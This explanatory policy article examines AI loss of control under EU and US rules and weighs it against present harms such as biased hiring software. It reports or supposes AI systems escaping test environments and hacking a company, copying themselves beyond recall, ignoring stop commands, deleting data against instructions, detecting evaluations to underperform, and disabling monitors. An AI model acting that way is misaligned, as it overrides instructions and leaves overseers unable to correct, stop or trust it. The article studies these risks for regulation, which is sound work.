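# Loss of human control over advanced AI as a regulatory concern, and whether the concern is proportionate

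## Two kinds of AI risk and two kinds of AI rule

In AI policy, loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Since 2023, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have addressed it in codes, statutes and bills, mostly through rules for the companies that train the most capable systems. Critics object that the danger is speculative and that it gets regulatory attention that should go to harms AI already causes, chiefly bias, discrimination and fraud. Defenders of the rules answer that nobody could repair a serious loss of control, so the law has to be in place before one happens.

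Two American cases, both in the news in the summer of 2026, show what each camp has in mind.

### A job applicant and a test that got out

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company whose human resources software screens job applications for employers. He claimed that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). In June 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, refused to throw out most of the recent additions to the lawsuit (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

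One claim that survived concerns what the lawsuit calls "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in a person's employment history. A program that never receives a medical record could still mark down people who took a year off for treatment, even if nobody intended it. No court has decided whether Workday's software does this. The company calls the claims false and maintains that its technology assesses only job qualifications and makes no hiring decisions. Claims Journal cites surveys in which more than 80% of US employers use AI in hiring. Lawsuits are still rare, and experts suspect this is partly because many applicants never learn that software screened them.

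The other case began inside a laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left the environment where it was testing their capabilities and hacked the AI startup Hugging Face (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to judge its models' safety (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson called the incident a warning about the risks of increasingly capable AI and pointed to the company's detailed published report.

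If a person had broken into Hugging Face, it would have been an ordinary computer crime. The senators were worried because the system had acted without an instruction to attack, and because later systems will be more capable. Mobley's complaint, by contrast, doesn't depend on a forecast. It concerns a series of decisions about a particular person, under laws that forbid discrimination, though Mobley still has to prove the claim.

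### The terms

A model is the program at the core of an AI product. It consists of a very large set of numbers, adjusted by training on data, that turn an input into an output. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies build many products on it. The EU's AI Act, the main European law on the subject, uses the term in this sense. Its definition in *Article 3* requires "significant generality" and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. An AI system is the working product, such as a screening tool or a chatbot. The Act distinguishes models from systems to provide legal certainty, according to *Recital 97*.

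An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing each step itself and acting through tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person still decides what to do with it, but an agent may act on its mistake before anyone has reviewed it.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators like it because a company can count it and because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, though compute is only a proxy for capability. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) gives the European thresholds as 10^23 operations for a general-purpose model and 10^25 for a model that the law treats as posing systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The higher threshold is not very exclusive,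 since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, already exceeds it.

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable models. American state laws define the term mainly by training compute. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk.

### Rules on uses and rules on models

*AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Much of the dispute over proportionality concerns the balance between these two sets of rules.

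Rules on uses depend on what people use AI for. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring. It places special duties on high-risk uses, which the Commission says include software that sorts CVs and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. Lighter duties apply at the third level, and most AI systems fall into the lowest, where the Act adds little or nothing. Using a general-purpose model to draft a poem therefore has hardly any legal consequence, while using the same model to rank job applicants triggers some of the heaviest duties in the Act.

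Many rules on uses are older than the technology. Mobley's lawyers rely on the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 and California's anti-discrimination law, neither of which was written with AI in mind. Fraud is likewise unlawful whether the swindler uses a cloned voice or a forged letter. Newer rules on uses tend to fill gaps around these laws. Since August 2026, for example, providers in the EU have had to make sure that chatbots disclose they are machines and deepfakes carry labels, requirements that the Commission presents as a way to reduce deception, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

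Rules on models apply to the model itself, before anyone has decided how it will be used. According to CSET, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them for systemic risks, assess and reduce those risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft and tampering. These duties fall on the company that trained the model, not on an employer who uses a chatbot to write job advertisements.

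Discrimination belongs mostly under rules on uses because it depends on how someone treats a person in a particular setting. Whether a hiring score is unfair depends on the job, the pool of applicants and how the employer uses the score. The developer of the underlying model may know none of this, but the employer and the vendor of the screening tool know it or could find out. They can compare rejection rates between groups, drop a proxy such as employment gaps, or hand doubtful cases to a person.

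Loss of control can arise before a system is put to use. Whether a system can escape a test environment or resist an instruction to stop depends on its capabilities, its tendencies, and the access and supervision that people give it. The developer is the first to see these things and often the only one able to change them. In the OpenAI case, the company was testing its own models and no customer was using them. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring or credit, which apply only once an employer or a bank starts using the product, would not have covered the incident.

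That division has exceptions in both directions. A bias in a general-purpose model can carry over into every product built on it. In a recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, EU lawmakers acknowledged that harmful biases can arise in models as well as in high-risk systems. The Act's definition of systemic risk also covers harm to fundamental rights, so discrimination on a large enough scale can come under the rules on models. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, however, CSET explains that a provider must always assess loss of control, but addresses a threat to fundamental rights only if it identifies one as a systemic risk of its model. In the other direction, people can lose control gradually, by handing decisions to software until nobody can check them any more. Rules on uses can help prevent this, and the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk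 systems.

### From the extinction statement to the proposed ban

Loss of control moved from open letters into enforceable law in a little over three years:

- In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
- In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of the most capable models, problems of control among them.
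- On 1 August 2024 the EU AI Act entered into force, with a chapter on general-purpose models that the Commission's original proposal of 2021 had lacked.
- In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models.
- On 10 July 2025 the European Commission released the Code of Practice, by which providers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act.
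- In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that obliges frontier developers to be open about their safety practices and to report certain incidents.
- On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.
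- On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a federal bill to ban superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, and to pause the most advanced development until new safety rules exist, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

Cappelletti thinks the last of these, a bill, is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder measures.

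### The question of proportion

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, a philosopher and two computer scientists, replied to the extinction statement on the day it appeared. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They supposed that most of the signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would take a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. If so, they reasoned, harms already under way deserve more weight, and people can act on them now. They still wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation, without dominating it, and supported precautions against dangers that have not yet materialised. The evidence on how far off runaway AI is has changed a good deal since they wrote.

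Stated neutrally, the critics' question is whether the weight regulators give to loss of control is in proportion to the weight they give to present harms. Weight can include legal duties, money and staff, enforcement dates, and legislators' attention, and a government might be balanced on one of these but not on another. "Proportion" also has a technical meaning in law, which can give a different answer from the everyday meaning.

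The critics' most concrete example is the timetable of the EU's AI Act. Its duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and access to essential services, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day the Commission's powers over models began. But an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A European applicant in Mobley's position can still rely on ordinary anti-discrimination law, but must wait sixteen months longer for the Act's rules on screening software.

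The amending regulation attributes the change to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, so the change does not necessarily mean that lawmakers ranked one danger above the other. The European Parliament briefing records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested such standards for general-purpose models and instead pointed companies to the Code of Practice. A critic may fairly ask why the Code came out three weeks before the duties it supports took effect in August 2025, while all but one of the standards for high-risk systems were still in development in October 2026. But the same amendment also addressed a present harm by banning AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026.

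The two kinds of risk are hard to compare. *Article 3* defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. For discrimination and fraud, investigators can estimate both from past cases, even if many victims never come forward. No such record exists for loss of control on a catastrophic scale, and informed people disagree widely about its probability. Its possible severity is far greater, so a regulator who puts the chance at one in a hundred and one who puts it at one in a million can apply the same definition and set opposite priorities.

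## What losing control of an AI system means

Regulators who disagree about the probability of loss of control may be estimating different events. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, called the notion "poorly defined to date" and thought it covered a "very wide spectrum" of phenomena. These range from a chatbot bypassing one of its own safety rules, which technically counts, to human extinction.

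### Four test cases

Four invented cases help to compare the definitions. In each, the system runs on a general-purpose model, so that no definition excludes it for being too specialised.

- A retailer's agent sets prices and orders stock. An employee sends it a command to stop, but it goes on ordering for ten minutes, until a technician revokes its access. The episode costs $5,000.
- A benefits office uses software that scores applicants for the risk of fraud. The vendor has closed, and the staff who once assessed claims by hand have left. Nobody can explain a score or reverse it, and switching the software off would stop all payments. Wrongly refused claims come to $40 million.
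- A trading program sells shares into a falling market, other programs react to its sales, and prices collapse. The exchange halts trading after 25 minutes, by which time investors have lost $5 billion.
- While carrying out a task, an agent copies its own model to servers in several countries. The developer can switch off the original but cannot find all the copies, which keep running without an operator. They have done no damage so far.

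### The official definitions

The EU's Code of Practice is concerned with people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The "or" could mean that people have lost control once they lack any one of the three abilities, or only once they lack all three. The retailer's agent was out of control for ten minutes on the first reading, because the employee could not reliably stop it, but not on the second, because the technician could. The definition sets no minimum for damage or duration.

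Some real events already fit the wider reading of "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety lab Apollo Research, mention a coding system that wiped a production database despite an instruction to change nothing, and Operator, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They doubt that the Code should cover such events.

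The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, has since adopted similar wording. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the panel's brief on the breach of Hugging Face, treats control as lost when people have no reliable way to direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The word "autonomous" might exclude the benefits software, if that software only returns a score when a clerk submits a claim.

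The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, adds the condition that once one or more general-purpose systems operate "outside of anyone's control", regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The copied model meets this condition. The retailer's agent does not, because a technician stopped it easily, and neither does the trading program, because the exchange could halt the market.

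The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), instead required "no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, keeps that phrase. The difference matters when recovery is possible but would do great damage. Suppose engineers could stop a system only by shutting down a large cloud provider for a week. They would have a clear path, so the older wording might not apply, but the newer wording would. Stix and colleagues had criticised the 2025 edition for leaving this kind of case open.

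Readers also differ over how much harm the new definition implies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts it, saying it limits the term to scenarios with catastrophic or existential risk. Taken literally, though, the definition also covers a harmless model that nobody could recall. The Safety Report's discussion is narrower than its definition and concentrates on particularly severe scenarios. These would require a system with the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting that gives it the access and opportunity.

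### Obeying an order and interpreting it

None of these definitions explains what being in control consists of. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, distinguishes four types of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder.
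- Under what Yampolskiy calls aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it waits for no command and stops at a gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

At each step the car makes more of the decisions and the passenger makes fewer. Yampolskiy thinks neither end of the range is safe. People can give a fully obedient car contradictory or malicious orders, and a car that decides everything has taken control from its passengers, even if it aims to help them. Loss of control in this sense need not threaten anyone's existence. Yampolskiy's pessimism is also about a worst case he chose deliberately, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, whereas a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable.

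Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use these types to build a working definition of loss of control in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rename aligned control "intention-based" to avoid confusion with the broader idea of alignment. They define control as lost when implicit or intention-based control fails and developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. They leave out explicit control because literal obedience can be dangerous and no system could fully obey the order "Disobey my orders". They also leave out delegated control, where the system no longer waits for commands.

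This makes the retailer's agent harder to classify. If it spent the ten minutes completing half-finished orders so that the retailer would not pay twice, it behaved like the car that pulls over, and implicit control held, but if it disregarded the command, control failed. The employee would see the same thing either way, so an investigator would need the agent's logs to tell which happened.

### A scale of severity and persistence

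Stix and colleagues propose degrees of loss of control, based on severity and persistence, instead of a single dividing line. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both preventing further unintended actions by the system and halting the damage it has already started.

They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that could fit at least one of four leading definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. From this review they drew three categories:

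- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. None was a deviation.

The boundary between deviation and bounded loss is $1.4 billion. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. They then converted dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

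score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Damage of $550 trillion scores 100, and every tenfold increase in damage adds about seven points. The boundary for loss of control, $1.4 billion, scores 62. With the invented figures, the retailer's agent scores 25, the benefits office 52 and the market crash 66, so only the crash would count as loss of control.

The benefits office case shows a weakness in the method. Its harm is very hard to interrupt, yet its cost places it among the deviations, which are supposed to be easy to contain. Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart cannot distinguish a lasting harm that costs little from a brief one that costs a lot. The copied model is the most persistent of the four, but it has no score because it has caused no damage. Stix and colleagues accept that money is an imperfect proxy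 and don't present their boundaries as exact.

They argue that deviations should not count as loss of control, partly because none of the 12 scenarios falls below the boundary. This is weak evidence because people who write about the dangers of future AI tend to describe disasters. The lowest cost in any scenario is $30 billion, so the same literature would support a boundary at $10 billion just as well. Their argument from the Code's text is better. The Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and a single deleted database does not have that impact.

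### Active and passive loss

In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by disabling a monitor or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee meaningfully, or that they have little incentive to oversee. The benefits office is a passive case because the software never resisted anyone, and the office itself gave up the staff and the alternatives it would need to overrule the software.

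Loss of control can begin with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. Neither result amounts to loss of control, but an organisation in which both effects took hold could keep a human reviewer on every file and still lose the ability to tell when the software was wrong.

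Official texts differ on whether passive loss counts as loss of control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explicitly includes it. The 2026 Safety Report limits its chapter on loss of control to active loss and partly covers scenarios similar to passive loss in a chapter on human autonomy. Uuk and colleagues also leave passive loss out of their assessment. Two of the most thorough reviews of loss of control therefore exclude cases like the benefits office, though its applicants are far worse off than the retailer.

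Passive loss also has no obvious starting date. *Signals in the Noise* describes people gradually losing control through drift, dependency and their displacement from the systems that govern collective life. It also cites a definition by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, in which a system strays so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return it to a safe state. This definition, which the institute pairs with warning levels from 0 to 5, fits gradual loss better than a single threshold would.

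Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, go further and argue that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People in control must also be able to revise their goals, and they need a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and helpers whose goals roughly match their own. AI can damage any of these. For instance, if fake evidence made with AI swamps a court, the judges may no longer be able to establish the facts, even though no AI has disobeyed or replaced them.

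Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to a person or group and to a level. In the market crash, the trading firm loses control of its program and investors lose control of their savings, while the exchange keeps enough control of the market to halt it. There is no single answer to whether "humans" lost control in such a case.

The drawback of this definition is that it is broad. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time, and one of their examples is AI that wrongly flagged benefits applicants in the Netherlands for fraud. Critics of the frontier rules would call that a present harm, of the kind that gets neglected when people talk about losing control. Under this definition it is also a loss of control. A regulator with one team of inspectors would still have to choose between sending them to the benefits office and sending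 them to the AI laboratory, even though the definition seems to remove the conflict between the two concerns.

### Control as a feedback loop

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a theory of control that safety engineers developed before AI agents existed. In the simplest version, a controller sends commands through an actuator to a process, and a sensor reports the result. The controller then decides what to do next based on its own model of the process. Control is lost when the system leaves the limits set for safe operation.

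To analyse a system, engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, identify commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and work out how each could come about. For the retailer's agent, they would ask which part of the control loop accounted for the ten minutes. The stop command may have waited in a queue. The employee's screen may have shown the agent as idle while it was still working, or the employee may have wrongly believed that stopping the agent would also cancel its pending orders. Or the agent may have received the command and continued anyway. Only the last of these faults resembles disobedience, and each needs a different repair.

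This approach also explains how a system can fail when every part works as designed. In the market crash, each trading program may have followed its rules exactly, and the danger came from how the programs reacted to one another. In the benefits office, the software has become the controller of payments. The staff who are supposed to supervise it have no sensor, because they cannot see why it gave a score, and no actuator, because they cannot change the score.

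Barrett and colleagues don't try to solve alignment, and they leave open whether their framework would work for AI far more capable than today's. They record a dispute that matters for the copied model. Most writers treat loss of control as a hazard, a state that may lead to harm. Others consider it a harm in itself, because people suffer from losing control whatever happens next. A law that applies only after damage occurs would not yet cover the copies, even though it may already be too late to contain them.

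### Misalignment, misuse, malfunction and failed oversight

A misaligned system pursues goals that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intended. Misalignment can cause loss of control, but either can occur without the other. The 2026 Safety Report describes an agent trained by researchers to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, but nobody had lost control of it. Conversely, the trading program may pursue exactly the goal its owner intended and still crash the market.

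Uuk and colleagues argue that a system perfectly aligned with its developers would stay controllable, and that safety measures might also contain a misaligned one. Yampolskiy's gym example challenges the first claim, since a car that acts for its passenger's welfare can still leave the passenger no say. Whether the claim holds depends on whether the developers intended the system to accept correction even when it has reason to think they are wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper on controllability, distinguishes alignment, which shapes what a system does by default, from controllability, which is whether the system remains subject to explicit authority when its default behaviour is unsafe, contested or inadequate.

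Misuse means that a person directs a system to do harm. If a thief copied a model and ran the copies, the developer would have lost control of them, but the thief would control them. This would not be loss of control as the Safety Report defines it, which requires that a system be outside anyone's control. The distinction is less clear when someone deliberately releases a system from human control. The 2026 Singapore Consensus counts the deliberate release of highly agentic systems as another way loss of control could occur.

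An ordinary malfunction is an error that people can notice, stop and repair, such as an agent losing track of a task. The Safety Report covers these errors under reliability. A malfunction becomes a loss of control when people cannot stop the system in time. Stix and colleagues therefore treat malfunctions, like misalignment, as a possible trigger for loss of control, and conclude that solving alignment would not remove the risk.

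Failures of human oversight usually affect individual decisions. For example, a caseworker who is supposed to check a fraud score might approve it without reading the file. The office can still reopen the file, retrain the caseworker or replace the software. Passive loss of control begins when those remedies are no longer available, as in the hypothetical benefits office.

### Where the definitions disagree

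In 2025 US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that defines loss of control by listing seven kinds of behaviour (quoted in Stix and colleagues). The list includes acting contrary to instructions and operating beyond the scope that designers or operators intended. Most of the behaviours count as loss of control however little harm they cause.

The table applies each definition to the four cases. The entries are interpretations, since no court or regulator has ruled on such facts.

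| Definition | Agent ignores stop command | Benefits software nobody can reverse | Trading program crashes market | Copied model nobody can recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, wider reading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Yes, for ten minutes | Doubtful, as the software may not be autonomous | Yes, until the halt | Yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | No, if it follows its programming | Only if it broke its rules or exceeded its intended scope | Yes |
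| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | No, because the loss is passive | No, because the halt restored control | Yes |
| Uuk and colleagues | Only if the agent disregarded the command | No, because the loss is passive | Yes, if developers could not predict or steer it | Yes |
| Stix and colleagues | No, a deviation | No by cost, though hard to contain | Yes, bounded | No score until it does damage |
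| Barrett and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, for the retailer | Yes | Yes for the firm, no for the exchange | Yes, for the developer |

The copied model comes closest to a case everyone agrees on. The definitions differ on the retailer's agent because it acted against instructions only briefly and at little cost. They also differ on the benefits office because its software never acted against instructions, even though the people it affects have no way out.

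A regulator could call loss of control routine or speculative depending on which definition it adopts. Under the wider reading of the Code, it can treat loss of control much like fraud, counting incidents such as deleted databases and ignored commands, estimating how often they happen, and adding up the damage. The risk then looks certain but usually small. The Safety Report's definition covers what that report calls hypothesised scenarios, whose likelihood experts dispute and whose harm could extend to human extinction.

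Both sides can exploit this. A defender of the rules can cite an ignored stop command as proof that loss of control is already happening, then say that extinction is at stake. A critic can point out that no AI has permanently escaped human control, and on that basis dismiss a rule that also covers an agent nobody could stop for a day. Stix and colleagues worry particularly about the first mistake, because they fear that applying the term to minor events would make people more sceptical of the serious danger.

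Minor events can be evidence about major ones when the cause is the same. The retailer's delay is at least relevant to whether a more capable agent would hide a copy of itself if the agent read the stop command and carried on, but not if the command sat in a queue. This is a reason for a law to use more than one threshold. A duty to report could cover small failures, because investigators need to know their causes, while a power to take a model off the market could require evidence of a loss of control that could not practically be reversed.

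## Loss of control as a systemic risk in European Union law

EU law deals with loss of control mainly as a systemic risk. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't list them. A recital in the Act's preamble gives examples, including problems of control and discrimination. The later Code of Practice makes assessment compulsory for loss of control but not for discrimination. An earlier draft had made it compulsory for both, and the change led to one of the first concrete disputes over whether concern about loss of control is proportionate.

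### What makes a risk systemic

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk has three features:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
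- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the provider of a model to the companies that build on it and then to their customers.

Loss of control clearly has the first feature, because a model needs considerable ability to copy itself to foreign servers and hide there. Discrimination has the third feature more obviously than loss of control does. If a thousand employers screen applicants with tools built on the same model, a bias in that model may affect applicants to all of them.

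Much simpler programs can also discriminate, so it is unclear whether discrimination is "specific" to high-impact capabilities. A strict reading of the word covers only risks that weaker models could not pose, while a looser reading also covers risks that grow with capability, for instance because employers leave more decisions to a better model. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act institutionalises this kind of uncertainty instead of resolving it, which makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category.

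Recital 110 supports the looser reading because it describes systemic risks as increasing with both capabilities and reach. In one sentence, it lists several dangers that international approaches have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", models that copy themselves or train other models, and harmful bias and discrimination that models may cause, affecting individuals, communities or societies. The recital doesn't rank these dangers. It also creates no duties, since recitals only guide the interpretation of a law's articles.

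The Act uses a training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations to decide which providers have duties. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has high-impact capabilities. A provider can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the Commission then decides whether to accept the argument (EY, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The threshold therefore determines who normally has to assess systemic risks, but it doesn't measure how likely a model is to escape control or to discriminate.

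### The four compulsory risks

The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted it. In the final text of July 2025, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, specify four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model makes attacks or accidents easier or worse.
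- Loss of control, under the broad definition discussed above.
- Cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- Harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The entry on loss of control lists eight possible sources of the risk. Three are abilities to change or multiply AI: self-replication, self-improvement, and autonomously creating or improving other AI models or systems. Another is self-reasoning, which includes a model's ability to detect whether someone is evaluating it. The rest are misalignment with human intent or values, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking.

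A longer appendix sorts the sources of all systemic risks into what a model can do, what it tends to do, and the circumstances in which it operates. The first group includes evading human oversight, long-term planning and automating AI research. The second includes "colluding" with other AI systems and discriminatory bias. The third includes access to tools and the level of human oversight.

All eight items in the entry on loss of control concern the model's abilities and tendencies. The definition is wide enough to cover a benefits office that can no longer overrule its software, but no item mentions staff who have left or lost their skills. A provider that works from the list will mostly look for active loss of control.

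### From identification to reporting

The chapter's duties start during development. A provider runs quick tests at trigger points it sets itself, such as a certain amount of training compute, and must complete the full procedure before it puts the model on the market.

The company first identifies risks. Its list must include loss of control and the three other compulsory risks. It also considers possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and adds any that are systemic. It then writes scenarios for each risk. In a loss-of-control scenario, for example, the model might disable the program that monitors it while working on the company's own code.

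To analyse the risk, staff then gather evidence from outside the model, such as research papers and records of past incidents, test the model itself, and work out how each scenario could unfold. They estimate probability and severity. The estimate can be as rough as the word "moderate" or as exact as a percentage range combined with a sum in euros. A particular weakness of tests for loss of control is that a model may recognise the test and behave differently during it. The Code's definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms.

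The company has the most freedom when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each compulsory risk, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. For loss of control, the lower tier might be a model that works unsupervised for a day, and the higher tier one that gets past the company's monitoring in tests. The company must also leave a safety margin in case the tests underestimate the model or the safeguards fail. But it chooses the tiers itself and only has to justify them. The Code sets no maximum acceptable probability of losing control, so two companies with equally capable models could follow the procedure correctly and reach opposite decisions.

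If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then identify and analyse the risks again and decide whether they are acceptable. Safeguards could include filtering the model's outputs or giving access only to vetted users at first. The company must also protect the model against theft and leaks. The Code lists AI models as insider threats, along with disgruntled employees, because a model might copy itself outside the company.

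Finally, the company must send a report to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must justify the company's decision that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. The Code does not require the company to wait for the AI Office's approval before release, and a company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version.

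Separate deadlines apply after a serious incident, counted from when the provider learns of its model's involvement:

| Incident | Initial report to the AI Office within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

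Illegal discrimination can fall under the last row, so a provider that learns of a serious case may have to report it, even if it never assessed its model for discrimination.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

Before the final text, the drafters published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The second draft, which the European Commission put out for comment, listed five risks that signatories would commit to treating as systemic. Four closely resemble the four in the final text, and the fifth was "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The draft's examples of this fifth risk were the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions, and models that pass illegal discriminatory patterns on to many products.

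In the third draft, discrimination moved to a second list of risks, which providers would assess only if they found them relevant. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris pointed out in *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* (Tech Policy Press) that this left just four compulsory risks. The second list also included privacy, the environment, financial stability and non-human welfare.

The drafters reasoned that downstream providers, the companies that build products on a model, are better placed to act against discrimination. The model's developer usually doesn't know the job or the applicants.

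This is a good reason to give downstream companies most of the work of preventing discrimination, but a weaker reason to excuse the developer from looking for it. The second draft had already distinguished between assessing a risk and mitigating it. It selected risks partly by whether model providers could meaningfully assess them, and the drafters had accepted that a provider might sometimes be able to assess a risk without being able to mitigate it. For example, a developer can give its model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. If the developer doesn't run this test, each of a thousand customers has to run it separately, or it doesn't get done. The drafters' reason also applies in part to harmful manipulation, which depends heavily on who uses a model and on whom, yet manipulation stayed on the compulsory list.

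In its response to the third draft, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models to car engines. Its director, Gaia Marcus, argued that regulators set safety standards for engines and don't separately certify each vehicle model built with one. The comparison supports testing the model for bias, since a defective engine is defective in every car. It works less well for discrimination caused by how an employer sets a cut-off score, which is more like a driver's mistake than an engine defect.

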